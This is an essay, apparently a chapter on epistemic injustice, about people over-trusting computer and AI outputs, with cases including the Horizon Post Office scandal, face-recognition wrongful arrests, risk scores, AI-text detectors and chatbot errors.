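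After the Post Office introduced the Horizon computer system, convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Either Horizon revealed thefts that the old accounts had missed, or it showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office could have found out which by looking for the missing money and checking the branches' transaction records for errors. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and had held back what it knew about Horizon's faults.

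Some people had better excuses than others for believing Horizon. Fujitsu engineers and some Post Office staff knew about its bugs, so they had no good reason to treat its figures as beyond doubt. Jurors heard that the system was robust and seldom heard about the bugs. Their confidence in it may have been reasonable given what they heard, in which case the blame lies with the people who withheld information about the bugs.

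Subpostmasters' accounts were given little weight. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton owed about £26,000 plus £321,000 in legal costs, and went bankrupt. His repeated calls were evidence in his favour, because a thief has little reason to keep reporting the loss. A denial alone would have been weak evidence, since a thief would also deny stealing. Similar complaints from hundreds of subpostmasters should have counted as strong evidence against Horizon, but helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems.

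Prejudice may have played a part. In 2023 a campaigner obtained a Post Office document that had instructed investigators to classify suspects by race, in offensive and outdated terms. The document doesn't show how often race influenced a decision to prosecute, and the convicted subpostmasters came from many backgrounds. A general suspicion that subpostmasters steal may have mattered more. If that suspicion persisted despite evidence against it, Fricker might count the result as an incidental testimonial injustice.

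In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions. According to *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (Davies-Jones, 2026), officials had assessed 1,002 cases by October 2025 and identified 611 people whose convictions the law had quashed.

### Presuming that computers work

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales presume that computers work correctly and that their evidence is accurate unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record used to have to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, just as the Post Office's Horizon software was arriving in branches. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rests on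 mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

It is unclear how many convictions resulted from the legal presumption that computers are reliable. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption wouldn't stop someone from misleading a court.

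If the Post Office had been obliged to show that its Horizon accounting system was reliable, the system's faults would have been an issue in every contested case, and defendants wouldn't have had to guess what to ask for, though a prosecutor determined to hide evidence might still have done so. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly requested Horizon data before her trial in 2010 and didn't get what they needed. The jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

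Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in March 2026 Lord Keen complained that ministers had had long enough to consider it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the same debate, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

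The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee took up the question in May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. Chakrabarti's amendment wouldn't have required that, because it exempted unchallenged evidence. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with members of the Lords, but did not include them in its *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made at the end of June.

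Any new rule will also have to establish how people can contest an output without access to the system that produced it, a question Baroness Kidron raised in the debate, according to Parallel Parliament. The difficulty is especially clear with Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. The Post Office said it had no information about Capture, so campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked with help from people who came forward. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that the Post Office has nevertheless objected to an appeal over Capture convictions.

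### Arrests after a face match

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software looks for similar faces, whether or not the culprit's is among them. If it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million faces will produce about ten innocent matches. Even if the software also finds the culprit, any one match has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the right person.

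If a witness then picks the matched person out of a line-up, the identification adds much less evidence than it seems to. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 90% of the time and an innocent lookalike 80% of the time. An identification would then raise the probability of guilt from about 9% to 10%. If the innocent suspects didn't look especially like the culprit, and witnesses picked them only 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 47%.

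Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* links at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the victims. They list 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States, and the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* later gives a total of 15. The total isn't an error rate, because it leaves out searches that led to the right person. It also leaves out anyone who never learned that a face match led to their arrest.

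Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, detectives thought she looked like the suspect and didn't check where she had been, although her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. Nobody asked for her account before the arrest, so she wasn't disbelieved at that stage. Fricker allows that this can still be a testimonial injustice, if prejudice is the reason nobody asks.

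Robert Dillon told police in Florida that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, where they were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. An employee had said the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away. His lawyers say police left these facts out of their warrant application. Over-trust in the software might explain why the police stopped looking for someone else, but it doesn't excuse keeping the evidence from the court.

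The clearest record of an officer weighing a machine's output against a person's word is Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), a lawsuit on behalf of the truck driver Jason Killinger that quotes the officer's body-camera footage. In 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger to a man the casino had barred for sleeping on the premises. Killinger showed a driving licence in his own name. The officer checked both men's licences and found them valid. The licences listed different eye colours and weights about 50 pounds apart.

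The officer considered that Killinger might be who he said he was, but doubted it, partly because the casino's "software is pretty cool" and partly because he thought Killinger was acting suspiciously. He suspected instead that a contact at the licensing department had given Killinger a second identity. Fingerprints later proved that Killinger had told the truth about who he was.

To prefer that theory, the officer had to think a false match was less likely than a corrupt official helping a man get back into a casino, and he had little basis for thinking so. This Is Reno (2026) reports that he apologised and testified that he had received no training in face recognition. In his recorded remarks he admires the software and shows no contempt for any group Killinger belonged to, so Fricker would probably call this a careless error rather than a testimonial injustice.

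Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match are Black, and Fortune (2023) reported that at least five Black plaintiffs had sued by September 2023. Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the software produced more false matches for people of colour. An officer who trusted every match equally would arrest innocent Black people more often, even without being prejudiced. Some officers may also be quicker to accept a match when the suspect is Black, but a list of wrongful arrests isn't enough to separate the two causes.

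The victims usually had to clear their names after the arrest. According to Common Dreams, Jalil Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail in Florida over a stolen vehicle, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets from his job in North Carolina. Some victims have won compensation. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Quran Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail.

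US courts have disagreed about whether officers are personally liable. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In Killinger's case, the judge gave the officer immunity for the arrest itself, but other claims against him continue and the city may be liable, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*.

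### Opioid scores and parole

In *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi discusses software that American doctors consult before prescribing strong painkillers. It converts a patient's prescription history into scores meant to indicate the risk of misuse or overdose. Her example is Kathryn, a patient with severe pain from endometriosis, whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz told in *Wired*. Kathryn's doctor stopped treating her, citing her score. Kathryn eventually worked out that the score was high because the records included her dogs' prescriptions under her name.

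Doctors have some reason to want such a score, because patients who misuse opioids may lie about it. But many people already regard patients who ask for opioids with suspicion, and a high score makes that suspicion look objective. Pozzi also objects, according to Kay and colleagues, that the software establishes without human intervention what concepts such as "addiction" mean for a patient's diagnosis. Kathryn could point out that the dogs' drugs weren't hers, but a patient whose records are accurate may have no way to argue that the score misinterprets them.

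In *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies* (2022), John Symons and Ramón Alvarado discuss Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whom a New York parole board refused to release despite his nearly spotless record of rehabilitation. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated him high risk. Rodríguez discovered that one of the answers behind his score was wrong, but the program's maker kept its formula secret, so he couldn't show how much the error had affected his score. He gave officials his evidence but remained in prison.

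Symons and Alvarado argue that this secrecy makes epistemic injustice easier, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't know how the system reached it. In Rodríguez's case, though, officials could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score without revealing the secret formula to anyone. Even if COMPAS was generally reliable, the board had much less reason to believe this score once it had evidence that an input was wrong.

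### Students and AI-text detectors

Many programs for detecting AI-written text look at how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often do the same. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays on average as AI-written, but made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Some newer detectors are much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best one they tested almost never flagged human writing, except in very short passages.

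Even rare mistakes by an AI detector affect many students when a university checks every paper. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that a 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022. Suppose a detector has that false-alarm rate and catches 80% of AI-written papers. About 90% of its flags will be correct if 10% of papers are AI-written, but more than half will be wrong if only 1% are. A flag may be a good reason to talk to a student, but a teacher who treats it as proof is over-trusting the detector.

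Saved drafts can often show how a student wrote an essay, but an honest student who kept none may have only their word. ABC News in Australia reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had asked accused students for notes and internet search histories. The university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, most of them involving AI, and dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

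In 2023, an instructor at what was then Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its answers. ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other users, so its answers were almost worthless as evidence. At least one student proved their innocence with the timestamps on a saved document.

### When readers suspect a machine wrote it

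People can also distrust a true account because a machine helped to write it. In *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, which focuses on social media, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) argue that messages produced with the help of AI tend to receive less trust, and that this is only sometimes justified. Readers risk being gullible if they trust these messages as much as any others, but risk doing an injustice to honest people if they trust them all less.

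Suppose a tenant who writes poor English asks an assistant to polish her complaint about damp. Her landlord notices the style and decides that she made the problem up. The damp is real, and the landlord can confirm this by looking at the wall. Someone reading a stranger's post usually can't check it so easily, and an AI-text detector wouldn't help much, because it could only show who wrote the words, not whether they are true.

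Dishonest people can exploit this suspicion by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested a related tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation gained support if the report was in writing but not if it was on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video became common, so video may offer less protection now.

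### What carries over to AI assistants

The Horizon and face recognition cases had severe consequences because people with the power to prosecute or arrest believed the machine. A person who over-trusts an assistant at home usually has no such power. Assistants also usually lack information about private matters, such as whether a subpostmaster took money, unless an organisation connects them to its records. An employer or police force that made this connection would recreate much of the danger, and the assistant's fluent explanations could make a mistaken record more convincing.

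An assistant's answers are in one way easier to contest than Horizon's figures, because the accused person can often ask the assistant the same question again, and a different answer is evidence against the first. But she has to know that an assistant was involved, and an accusation can easily be passed on without its source. In Williams's case, the bank's investigator told police in one county about the face recognition, but told police in two others only that somebody had recognised her.

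In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had apparently confused him with another man with the same surname. The organisers later apologised. Checking the pages behind the summary might have exposed the mistake, but people who fear for an audience's safety can act on an accusation they only half believe.

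Other users do check what a chatbot tells them. ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl quickly established that the lawsuit made no such accusation and didn't publish the claim. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because Riehl hadn't believed what ChatGPT told him.

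There is little evidence about what people do when an assistant contradicts an expert. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues had 300 people judge medical answers from doctors and from an AI model. Participants couldn't reliably tell which were which, and they rated the AI's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. But in a 2024 study by Moritz Reis and colleagues, 2,280 participants found identical medical advice less reliable when it was attributed to AI, or to a doctor using AI, than when it was attributed to a doctor alone.

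The two results are compatible if people are wary of AI as a source but can't recognise its mistakes in a well-written answer. Jones and colleagues' comparison of human and AI advisers likewise suggested that the AI's arguments mattered more than the fact that it was an AI. Neither medical study had participants choose between a doctor and a chatbot that disagreed. A better test would give patients conflicting advice from both, vary which was right, and tell some patients how often each had been right before.
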